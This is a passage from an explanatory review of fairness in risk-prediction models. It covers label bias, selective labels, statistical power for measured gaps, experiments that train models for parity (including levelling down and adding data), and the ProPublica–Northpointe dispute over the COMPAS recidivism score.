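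Throwing away information also closed the gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them all their average risk, which made the FPRs equal but lowered the AUC for Black defendants to 0.57. This weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that requiring equal error rates encourages developers to collect better data on badly predicted groups. The objection has less force against equalized odds, which also requires equal TPRs. At the same FPR, a score with an AUC of 0.57 will normally have a lower TPR than one with an AUC of 0.75, so the degraded score would fail that requirement.

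Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that applying one threshold to the best available risk estimates is usually fairer than equalizing error rates. Their argument is persuasive when the question is whether a tool applies the same standard to everyone, but it doesn't make unequal errors harmless, and it depends on good estimates. In their example, a bank estimates risk from postcodes alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas.

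An auditor can show that different base rates don't fully explain a model's gap by finding another model with similar accuracy and a much smaller gap. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) search all models of a given type that perform about as well as the current one for the smallest gap. They found such models for COMPAS, whose gap between Black and white defendants was larger than that of any model in their set.

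### Outcomes recorded wrongly

All of these checks compare scores with recorded outcomes. If the records are wrong more often for one group, a problem Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias, a model can pass every check and still be unfair. For instance, arrests are an imperfect measure of offending, and health costs are an imperfect measure of illness.

Suppose the outcome in the running example is a disease, and doctors test everybody in group A. In B they test everyone who scores 0.8 but only half of the others, and they record untested patients as healthy. The score hasn't changed, but its results in B have:

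| Group B, flagging at 0.8 | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 41.0% | 28.5% |
| Within-group AUC | 0.754 | 0.808 |
| FPR | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| FNR | 61.0% | 43.9% |
| Outcome rate among people scoring 0.2 | 20% | 10% |
| Outcome rate among people scoring 0.5 | 50% | 25% |

Less testing makes the tool look better in B, because the missing cases are all people it ranked low. In the record, the tool seems to rank patients more accurately in B than in A and to overestimate B's risk. A developer trying to correct the apparent overestimate might lower B's scores from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.25. The new scores would be perfectly calibrated against the record, and doctors who relied on them would test even fewer people in B.

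*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) studies what happens when developers train models on records that count untested patients as healthy, a common practice in models that predict sepsis and hospital-acquired infections. The paper distinguishes disparate censorship, where doctors test one group less often than another, from undertesting, where they test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Disparate censorship may be reasonable if the group tested less often has less disease.

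Undertesting doesn't always distort a model's ranking. If doctors miss fewer cases as risk rises, the missing diagnoses lower the recorded risk without changing the order of patients, and a model with enough data can still learn that order. Chang and colleagues prove that gaps in AUC and cross-group AUC vanish under conditions of this kind. But the conditions are strict, because the available data must determine the outcome perfectly and doctors must decide whom to test using the same scale of risk that determines who is ill.

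The simulations used two groups of equal size and gave each patient ten characteristics. One model was trained on true outcomes and another on recorded outcomes, and both were judged by the true ones. When doctors undertested the group with more disease, the gaps in AUC and cross-group AUC for the model trained on recorded outcomes grew as more cases went unrecorded. When doctors undertested the group with less disease, that model's AUC gap never exceeded 0.01 and its cross-group gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, close to the results of the model trained on true outcomes. Undertesting the group with more disease removes far more cases from the record because most ill patients belong to it. The gaps also grew when the characteristics that signalled the disease differed between the groups.

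Chang and colleagues could measure this harm because they had created the true outcomes. A hospital has only its records, so its audit might look like the right-hand column of the table. They found unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of American hospital records with 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive seven of nine common tests, including chest X-rays and blood cultures. This does not prove undertesting, because the comparison did not adjust for risk.

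*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't reveal label bias, because a real difference between groups and a difference in how their outcomes are recorded can produce the same data. Researchers can sometimes compare the outcome with another measure of health or recheck a sample of records, but distinguishing the two may require a dedicated experiment.

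A sample can mislead even if every outcome in it is recorded correctly. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the sample included 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of the people with the outcome in the first group and only 25% in the second. Someone with a true risk of 50% would then appear to have a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model trained on this sample would be well calibrated when tested on it, but would underestimate risk in the full population, especially in the second group.

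### Outcomes that depend on the decision

In courts and banks, the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome, which is known as the selective labels problem. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have offended if released, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. According to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), the problem arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

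Evaluators often take the shortcut of testing a tool only on people whose outcomes are known. Suppose a court already detains everyone in the running example who scores 0.8. Among the people it releases, the AUC is 0.653 in A and 0.664 in B, compared with 0.754 in each full group. At a threshold of 0.5, the FNR among those released is 21.1% in A and 40.0% in B, compared with 6.8% and 24.4% in the full groups. The tool looks worse than it is because the released group excludes most of the people it correctly ranks high. In other settings, the shortcut can make a tool look better than it is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests on approved loan applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair lending algorithms were for all applicants.

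Without further assumptions, the evaluator can only calculate a range for each group's FPR. If all 500 detained people in A would have offended, A's FPR at the 0.8 threshold is 0, and if none would have, it is 61.7%. The range for B is 0 to 26.7%. Because these ranges overlap, the evaluator can't even tell from the court's records which group has the higher FPR. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses such ranges to judge whether a tool achieves the best available combination of accuracy and fairness. It considers every pattern of missing outcomes that the data allow and applies each one to both the tool and its possible alternatives.

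Evaluators can narrow the range by estimating the missing outcomes, which lenders call reject inference. Coston and colleagues predict the outcomes of rejected applicants from those of similar accepted ones. This works only if the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If a loan officer rejected people for worrying behaviour in an unrecorded interview, the predictions will be too optimistic. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the share of people accepted in each group needs no such correction because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

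Researchers can also estimate missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges. New York City assigns bail judges to cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would detain, and the outcomes of those cases help researchers estimate what they can't observe under strict judges. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used New York bail data to examine an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which accounted for 77% of the total racial difference in its recommendations. This method corrects for missing outcomes, but a calibrated score can also produce such a gap when base rates differ. In *Building Nondiscriminatory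 Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), the same researchers built algorithms that removed the gap and predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for the outcomes that detention had hidden.

### Confidence intervals for rates and AUCs

Chance affects every measured gap, even when the sample is representative and its outcomes are correct. A rate p measured on n people has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and its 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. Here n is the number of people without the outcome for an FPR, and the number with it for a TPR or FNR. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 3%, the interval around an FPR of 20% is ±2.5 percentage points, but the interval around a TPR of 70% is ±16.4 points because only 30 people have the outcome.

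In the running example, the FPR gap at the 0.8 threshold is 17.6 points. A's rate is 24.4% of 410 people, with a standard error of √(0.244 × 0.756/410), or 2.1 points. B's rate is 6.8% of 590 people, with a standard error of 1.0 points. The groups contain different people, so the squares of the two standard errors add, giving the gap a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from 13.0 to 22.2. With a tenth as many people and the same rates, the interval would run from 3.0 to 32.2, so an auditor could not tell whether the gap was small or large.

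Real audits can rest on even smaller numbers. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a comparison of TPRs by race for a model that predicts hospital readmission, in which two of the groups had 43 and 31 readmissions. If both TPRs were about 50%, the gap between them would have a margin of error of 23 points. The true uncertainty is larger because some patients were readmitted more than once. Verdicts near the limit could also change with the numerical settings, which slightly alter the computer's arithmetic. When the researchers ran the same model with different settings, 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose intervals included the 5-point limit changed, but none of the 43 whose intervals excluded it did.

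The standard error of the AUC needs a different formula, because each person appears in many pairs. The usual one comes from a 1988 paper by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson. Each person with the outcome is assigned the share of people without it who score lower, and each person without the outcome is assigned the share of people with it who score higher, counting ties as half. The squared standard error is the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of people with the outcome, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of people without it.

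In group A, the variances are 0.040 among the 590 people with the outcome and 0.061 among the 410 without it. The squared standard error is 0.040/590 + 0.061/410, or 0.00022. The standard error is therefore 0.015, and the interval for the AUC runs from 0.725 to 0.783. Group B has the same interval. The measured AUCs are equal, but the difference between them has a margin of error of 0.04. With 100 people in each group, that margin would be 0.13. Comparing two models on the same patients requires an extra term, because their AUCs tend to rise and fall together.

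### Measures that rise as groups shrink

Some measures are less precise in small samples and also too high on average. Expected calibration error is one example. It is computed by grouping people into bins by score and averaging the absolute difference between the average score and the outcome rate in each bin. Chance produces some difference in nearly every bin, and absolute differences can't cancel out. If a score is perfectly calibrated and everyone in a bin has a 50% risk, the bin's outcome rate will miss 50% by an average of 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 people in the bin, and by 12.3 points with 10. A minority group can therefore look worse calibrated than the majority only because it is smaller.

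Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, reduce this bias by subtracting the error that chance alone would produce. They also adjust the number of bins so that the outcome rate keeps rising with the score and every bin has at least 10 people. In simulations with both good and poor calibration, sample size affected their version less than the others they compared.

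It could not make up for a lack of data, however. Petersen and colleagues tested a model of reoffending on a fifth of 4,652 records of young people in Catalonia, and compared 41 groups with at least 100 people each. The intervals were so wide that the researchers could draw almost no reliable conclusions about fairness. A depression model tested on about 160,000 people, with at least 2,000 in each group, gave much clearer results. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups.

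Small samples inflate ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, for the same reason. When Borchers and Baker simulated groups of equal size with identical true curves, the median value was 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The running example's 0.047 would be unremarkable in a test on 500 people. The values also had a long upper tail, especially when one group was much smaller than the other. With 100 people, the 95% interval of simulated values started at 0.03, so reading it the usual way would suggest a definite gap where none existed.

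### How large a gap a test can detect

*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* found that no standard distribution fits ABROCA, so it proposes a permutation test. The test randomly shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates ABROCA each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values exceed the value from the original data, the gap is statistically significant.

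The test needs a lot of data. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With 500 people in each group, the test reached that level only for AUC differences of 0.1 or more, and even 2,000 people in total were too few for a difference of 0.05. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the sample, the chance of detecting even a 0.1 difference stayed low with 2,000 people.

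Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, apply a permutation test to the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. They shuffle labels only among people with the same outcome, because equalized odds compares such people. They also estimate the smallest gap that an audit could be expected to detect:

Minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of people with the outcome in the smallest group, and p is a typical TPR, set at 30%. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point gap would require about 1,300 people with the outcome in each group, or about 44,000 people per group if the base rate were 3%.

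They tried this on simulated patients with 16 diseases. Some of the results, averaged over the diseases, were:

| Groups compared by | Measured gap | People with the outcome in the smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
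| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was significant for fewer diseases, because one racial group had only nine people with the outcome. The age gap was never significant, but the audit was unlikely to detect a gap of that size, so this is not evidence that the model treats age groups equally. Across all 15 characteristics, the rank correlation between gap size and the number of significant results rose from 0.56 to 0.78 when each gap was divided by its minimum detectable gap.

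The formula is only a rough guide. Twelve of the 15 gaps were below the minimum it gave for them, yet ten of those were significant for at least 11 diseases. One reason is that the formula uses only TPRs in the smallest group, whereas the test also uses larger groups and FPRs. The patients were also simulated, so these gaps are not evidence about real hospitals.

Detecting a gap also depends on the choice of test. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), a permutation test almost never detected moderate differences in a model's errors between groups, while a fluctuation test detected a useful share of them. Some groups are too small for any test, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates that limit. For example, if a tool flags half of the population, it will flag all four members of a group one time in 16 by chance. That is above the usual 5% threshold for significance,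 so a group of four can never provide significant evidence that the tool flags its members too often.

Showing that a gap is small takes more data than many audits have. An audit can establish that two TPRs differ by less than 5 points only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within 5 points of zero. At the 0.8 threshold in the running example, with 590 and 410 people who have the outcome, the interval extends 6 points either side of the measured gap, so 1,000 people per group would not have been enough even if the two measured TPRs had been identical.

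Testing many groups creates the opposite risk of finding gaps that don't exist. If there were no real gaps, an auditor who tested each of the 41 Catalan groups at the 5% level would expect about two significant results. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) therefore recommends that audits correct for the number of comparisons and report their statistical power alongside the estimates. The correction makes each test stricter, so each group needs more people to detect a gap of the same size.

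## Experiments that train or adjust models for parity

A developer who finds a real gap between groups can penalize it during training, adjust the finished scores or thresholds, or add data. The proofs show that when base rates differ, parity usually makes a model worse in some other way, but they don't show how much worse. In experiments, the loss has ranged from almost nothing to worse predictions for every group.

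### Penalties during training

Ordinary training makes a model's prediction error as small as possible. To push the model towards parity, a developer can add a penalty, so that training minimizes

prediction error + w × difference between groups

With w at 0, this is ordinary training. As w rises, the model gives up more accuracy for a smaller difference.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested such penalties on records of 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, 8.1 million from a US insurance database and 26,170 from intensive care in Boston. They predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, and grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity. For each of the 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping, they tried six penalties at ten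 weights each. Two penalties compared the scores of all patients in each group. The other four compared only patients with the same outcome, to encourage either equalized odds or equal true positive rates (TPRs) alone at every possible threshold.

Before any penalty, the readmission model for Stanford had an AUC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for Asian patients, so it ranked patients much less accurately in some groups than in others. It was well calibrated on average in each of these groups, with an average predicted risk within one percentage point of the actual risk.

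With few exceptions, the penalties aimed at error rates lowered performance in every group, and higher penalty weights lowered it further. Calibration generally got worse too. Most cross-group AUCs fell, although in some cases they moved closer together as one group's value rose and another's fell. One penalty was meant to bring the scores of readmitted men and women closer together, but at the highest weight the measured difference between them rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

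The penalties that ignored outcomes had more varied effects. At one weight, such a penalty raised the AUC for readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. But the test set contained only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that using penalties may exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained for parity. Treating parity as a fixed constraint on training might reduce accuracy less.

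### Equal error rates against guideline thresholds

A lower AUC doesn't show how much worse patients' treatment becomes. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on treatment with statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They used insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 to predict heart attacks and strokes within ten years. The estimated base rate ranged from 8.3% for Asian patients to 13.6% for Black patients. For about 82% of patients the ten-year outcome was unknown, mostly because their records stopped too early, so the researchers gave more weight to similar patients whose outcomes were known.

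They judged the models at two thresholds from US guidelines, 7.5% and 20%, and assumed that statins cut a patient's risk by 27.5%. Treatment would then lower a 7.5% risk by about 2.1 percentage points. Choosing 7.5% as the threshold therefore means judging the burden of taking statins as bad as a 2.1% chance of a heart attack or stroke.

The first experiment compared ordinary training on data from all groups with several alternatives. One trained a separate model for each group, some penalized differences in AUC or prediction error, and others gave extra weight to whichever group the model was currently performing worst on. Ordinary training typically produced the highest AUC in every group. The penalties and the worst-group methods didn't improve on it in any group and usually did much worse.

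No alternative consistently had a higher net benefit than ordinary training either. A few did slightly better in some groups, but only because their scores were better calibrated near the threshold. When the researchers corrected each model's threshold for miscalibration, no alternative beat ordinary training in any group.

The second experiment penalized violations of equalized odds. As the penalty grew, differences in error rates shrank towards zero, AUC fell in every group, and the scores bunched around the base rate. Bunching makes a fixed threshold misleading. A patient whose real risk is 5% might receive a score of 9% and be advised to take statins, while another whose real risk is 25% might score 15% and fall below the 20% threshold for more intensive treatment.

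Strong penalties clearly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Most of the loss came from miscalibration at the threshold, not from the lower AUC, so correcting the thresholds recovered most of it. But the correction also returned the differences in error rates to about their original size or made them larger. The penalty had equalized error rates largely by miscalibrating the scores, so that a score of 7.5% did not correspond to a 7.5% risk.

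Weak penalties did little harm and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had slightly overestimated risk and the penalty happened to counteract that. Recalibrating the ordinary model would correct the overestimation more directly.

These results are strong evidence against using equalized odds to choose who should be offered statins. They depend on two assumptions that Pfohl and colleagues state: doctors record outcomes equally well in every group, and they can treat everyone above the threshold. The second assumption doesn't hold in many public programmes.

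### When a programme has few places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that can each help only a small number of people. A county in Kansas could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail. San Jose had too few inspectors to visit all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties each year. El Salvador wanted to support the 10,000 students most likely to drop out, of about 300,000 in one region. The fourth programme, a hypothetical service, would help 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their crowdfunding targets.

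They wanted people in need to have the same chance of being selected whatever their group, which means equal TPRs. Their method takes an earlier set of people whose outcomes are known and ranks each group by score. For each person, it calculates what share of the group's people in need the programme would reach by selecting everybody down to that point. It then merges the groups into one list ordered by that share and fills the places from the top to find how many each group should get. In the next period, the programme gives each group that number of places and fills them with the group's highest scorers.

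Without the adjustment, the chosen models in Kansas reached white people in need 40–100% more often than Black people in need. The adjustment made the two rates nearly equal on later data. In all four settings, it changed PPV among those selected by at most one percentage point, which in Kansas would be five people out of 500. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of the Kansas population studied, varied more. A more complex method that chose the best model for each group did worse for them, probably because it relied on unstable estimates from a small group.

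Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell little partly because places were scarce, so the last people selected and the first people left out had similar risks. In the running example, moving a place from group A to group B replaces a person at A's cut-off with one at B's. If both have the same risk, the programme loses no accuracy on average.

| Places | Rule | TPR (A / B) | FPR (A / B) | PPV of all selected |
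|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Highest scores | 19.4% / 11.1% | 7.0% / 1.9% | 80% |
| 200 | Equal TPR | 16.0% / 16.0% | 5.8% / 2.8% | 80% |
| 700 | Highest scores | 67.8% / 39.0% | 24.4% / 6.8% | 80% |
| 700 | Equal TPR | 52.6% / 52.6% | 18.9% / 16.2% | 75.2% |

With 200 places, everyone selected scores 0.8 under both rules (a lottery chooses among people with that score), so the programme reaches just as many people with the outcome when TPRs are equal. This holds up to 487 places. With 700, equal TPRs require the programme to pass over people in A who score 0.8 and select people in B who score 0.5, so it reaches about 34 fewer people with the outcome.

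The small trade-off is consistent with the impossibility proofs. With 200 places, TPR and PPV are equal across the groups, but the false positive rate (FPR) is 2.07 times as high in A as in B, exactly the ratio Chouldechova's identity implies. That gap would matter more if selection meant detention instead of an offer of help.

Rodolfa and colleagues' work also differed from the clinical experiments in what it equalized. They equalized one rate at one cut-off, whereas the clinical penalties were designed to equalize rates at every threshold. They changed only how many people they selected from each group's list and left the scores alone, so the adjustment couldn't damage calibration or change the order of people within a group. They measured any loss of accuracy by PPV among the people selected, which matters to a programme with fixed places but doesn't measure accuracy further down the list.

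They expect parity to reduce accuracy more where places are plentiful or where the data predict the outcome much less well for one group. Four case studies can't establish how often parity is possible with little loss of accuracy, but they show that a large loss isn't inevitable. A programme can run the adjustment on past data to find out its own loss beforehand.

### Moving part of one group's scores

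Equal TPRs at one cut-off help little if staff use the whole ranking, for example to decide whom to see first. A developer might then want to narrow the gap between the two cross-group AUCs. Earlier methods often did this by giving both groups the same distribution of scores, which can greatly reduce AUC. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) changes only some of the scores in one group.

Their method relies on optimal transport, a way of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The cost of moving a score is the square of the distance it moves. For two groups of the same size, the cheapest plan matches the highest score in one with the highest in the other, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. The procedure has five steps:

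1. Find the group whose members with the outcome more often rank below the other group's members without it. In the running example this is B, whose cross-group AUC is 0.600.
2. Match B's scores in the training data to A's by optimal transport.
3. Choose a share of B, starting from the highest scorers, and give them the scores they were matched to. Leave everybody else's score unchanged.
4. Adjust new people's scores by interpolation. If training scores of 0.40 and 0.42 became 0.50 and 0.54, a new score of 0.41 becomes 0.52.
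5. Repeat this for shares from 0% to 100%, record the AUC and the cross-group gap each time, and discard any setting that another beats on both.

The method starts with the highest scorers in B because it most needs to lift the people in that group who have the outcome. Nobody knows who they are when the tool is in use, but they are most common among the high scorers. Lifting people at random would also lift many who don't have the outcome.

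Applied to the running example, with ties broken by lot, the procedure gives these results:

| Share of B moved | Pooled AUC | xAUC(A, B) | xAUC(B, A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.773 | 0.883 | 0.600 | 0.283 |
| Top 35% | 0.757 | 0.823 | 0.656 | 0.168 |
| Top 50% | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.711 | 0.053 |
| Everyone | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.767 | 0.068 |

Moving the top half of B removes most of the gap and lowers AUC by about 0.03. Moving everyone lowers AUC further and leaves a larger gap, because it overshoots and gives B the higher cross-group AUC.

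The table doesn't show calibration. After half of B has moved, 500 people in B have a score of 0.8, but only 62% of them have the outcome, compared with 80% in A. At the 0.8 threshold, B's FPR rises from 6.8% to 32.2%, above A's 24.4%. So a score adjusted for ranking shouldn't also be used as an estimate of risk.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with three others on simulated data, bank marketing records, COMPAS records and 43,945 clinical records for predicting autism. On the first three datasets it had the highest AUC at every size of gap. On the autism data it did best over most of the range, but a method that aligned both groups completely reached a smaller gap and lost substantial AUC. It was also faster than the closest competing method, taking about 6 minutes on the autism data compared with 35.

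A second test covered only the highest scorers, meaning the top 10% in the autism data and the top 30% in the other datasets. The method often improved ranking accuracy and narrowed the cross-group gap compared with the original model. But the researchers had first retrained the model to rank top scorers well. In the autism data, retraining alone raised AUC among the top scorers from 0.633 to 0.749, so it probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. The test therefore doesn't show that narrowing the gap improves ranking.

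The autism model's gap may partly reflect different base rates, since 3.1% of male patients and 1.0% of female patients in the records had a diagnosis. It is therefore unclear whether the gap needs narrowing. If doctors miss autism more often in girls, raising girls' scores could make them more accurate. If they don't, it would send more girls for unnecessary assessments.

### Levelling down

An adjustment can narrow a gap between groups by improving results for one group, worsening them for another, or both. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that common fairness methods tend to level down, making results worse for the better-served group, and that this harm is avoidable.

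A loss to the better-served group is sometimes necessary to help another group. When Rodolfa and colleagues reallocated a fixed number of places in Kansas, Black people in need became more likely to get help and white people in need became less likely to, because one group couldn't gain unless another lost. Ranking the patients in group A less accurately, however, doesn't free anything that could help patients in group B.

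Making the groups' ROC curves identical can lower performance for both groups. As with equalized odds at a single threshold, the shared curve can't be above either group's own curve, so the best possible shared curve follows the lower of the two at each FPR. In the running example, where the curves cross, this would reduce the AUC from 0.754 in both groups to 0.731. Each group's true positive rate would fall at the FPRs where its curve had been higher and would stay the same elsewhere.

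Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2025), in *FROC*, limit this loss by letting the ROC curves differ by a small tolerance. Their method adjusts a trained classifier's output. They prove that under certain conditions the method loses no more AUC than the tolerance makes necessary, though it still causes some levelling down.

The 2020 clinical experiments and the 2022 heart study give the broadest indication of how often training for parity harms the groups it is meant to help. In both, the worst-served group usually lost accuracy along with the others. This is worse than levelling down in the usual sense, where only the better-served groups lose accuracy.

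Both studies used health records and looked mainly at changes to training, so they don't show how often the same results would occur in other fields or with other methods. They do show that a smaller gap between groups is poor evidence of improvement on its own. If a developer reports each group's results before and after the adjustment, readers can see whether any group did better.

### Adding data

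Another approach is to improve predictions for the worse-served group, and a common suggestion is to collect more data. The extra data often come from another source, such as a hospital with different patients. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether such data help, using records from intensive-care units at 12 American hospitals.

Researchers trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and tested it on 400 others from the same hospital. They then added 1,000 patients from a second hospital to the training data and measured how accuracy changed in each racial group. At one hospital, adding data from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy for white patients, for Black patients and overall, but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding more data from the same hospital also sometimes made a group's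 results worse.

Sensible rules for choosing the extra data didn't work reliably. Tan and colleagues tried picking the hospital with the highest share of patients from the group they wanted to help, the one with the most such patients, and the one whose patients were most similar. None of these rules had a statistically significant relationship with the change in that group's accuracy.

They also tried recalibrating the model after adding data. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy when the added data came from the best, median and worst source for each group.

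| Added source | Recalibrated? | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining new data with recalibration gives better results in the worst case as well as the best. Their averages support this for white patients, but for Black and "Other" patients the worst case got worse. This may be because they recalibrated on only 200 patients, few of whom would have been from a minority.

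Small samples are a problem throughout the study. At the hospital where accuracy usually fell for "Other" patients, they made up about 5% of patients, or roughly 21 in a test set of 400. One extra mistake would change their accuracy by almost 5 points. In a second dataset, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent group included only 17 Black patients. The unpredictable results may come partly from chance and partly from real differences between hospitals. Either way, a developer can't assume that a larger dataset will help a particular group.

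The best predictor they found was whether the new data brought the share of a group that the model flags closer to the group's base rate. This relationship is partly arithmetic. The gap between the two shares is the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, divided by the group's size. The error rate is the sum of those numbers divided by the group's size, so it can't be smaller than the gap. A developer who uses the rule to choose a data source also needs known outcomes for the group's patients at the hospital where the model will be used, and can use those outcomes to measure the group's accuracy directly.

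## Audits of the COMPAS recidivism score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk score developed by Northpointe, now called Equivant. American courts consult it when they set bail, pass sentence or consider parole. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), courts had used it on more than a million people since 1998. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS by race, and the argument that followed prompted the proofs that calibration and equal error rates conflict. ProPublica and Northpointe analysed the same records and mostly agreed on the numbers, but they disagreed about which numbers mattered.

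### ProPublica's error rates

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept the 11,757 people scored at that stage and looked up their later criminal records. They counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and missed court dates. They could calculate error rates for 7,214 people.

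COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. ProPublica treated everyone with a score of 5 or more as flagged, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
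|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| FPR | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| FNR | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| PPV | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |
| New arrest among people scored low | 35.0% (532 of 1,522) | 28.8% (461 of 1,600) |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) based their accusation of racial bias on COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants, and it missed white reoffenders far more often than Black ones. The samples are large enough to rule out chance, since the 95% interval for the gap in false positive rates runs from 18 to 25 percentage points.

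The pattern also holds when ProPublica flags only scores of 8 or more, with an FPR of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap is smaller in percentage points than at the lower threshold, but the ratio is larger. A separate COMPAS score for violent crime had an FPR of 38.1% for Black defendants and 18.5% for white defendants. Its FNR was 38.4% for Black defendants and 62.6% for white defendants.

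ProPublica also ran a regression and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same number of prior offences and the same later record. This is weaker evidence of bias than the error rates, because the regression included only a few of the facts that go into a COMPAS score, and other questionnaire answers could account for some of the difference.

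### Northpointe's reply

Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied for Northpointe later in 2016, in *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. The paper used "accuracy equity" to mean that the score had a similar AUC within each racial group, and "predictive parity" to mean that a label was correct about equally often in each group.

ProPublica's own results support the first claim. ProPublica measured concordance, which is similar to AUC but also accounts for how soon people reoffend, and found 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. An earlier validation study by Northpointe had found 67% and 69%, respectively.

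Northpointe looked at how often each label turned out to be wrong. In ProPublica's table, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants with medium or high scores had no new arrest. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. A judge who saw a medium or high score could therefore expect roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race.

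Both sets of figures come from the same table, and Chouldechova's identity relates them. The FPR for Black defendants was 1.91 times that for white defendants, which is the product of 1.63 for the difference in base-rate odds, 0.85 for the difference in PPV and 1.38 for the difference in true positive rates. If COMPAS had had equal PPVs and equal true positive rates for the two groups, Black defendants with no new arrest would still have been 1.63 times as likely to be flagged as white defendants with no new arrest. ProPublica's finding that false positive rates were unequal is therefore compatible with Northpointe's finding that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups.

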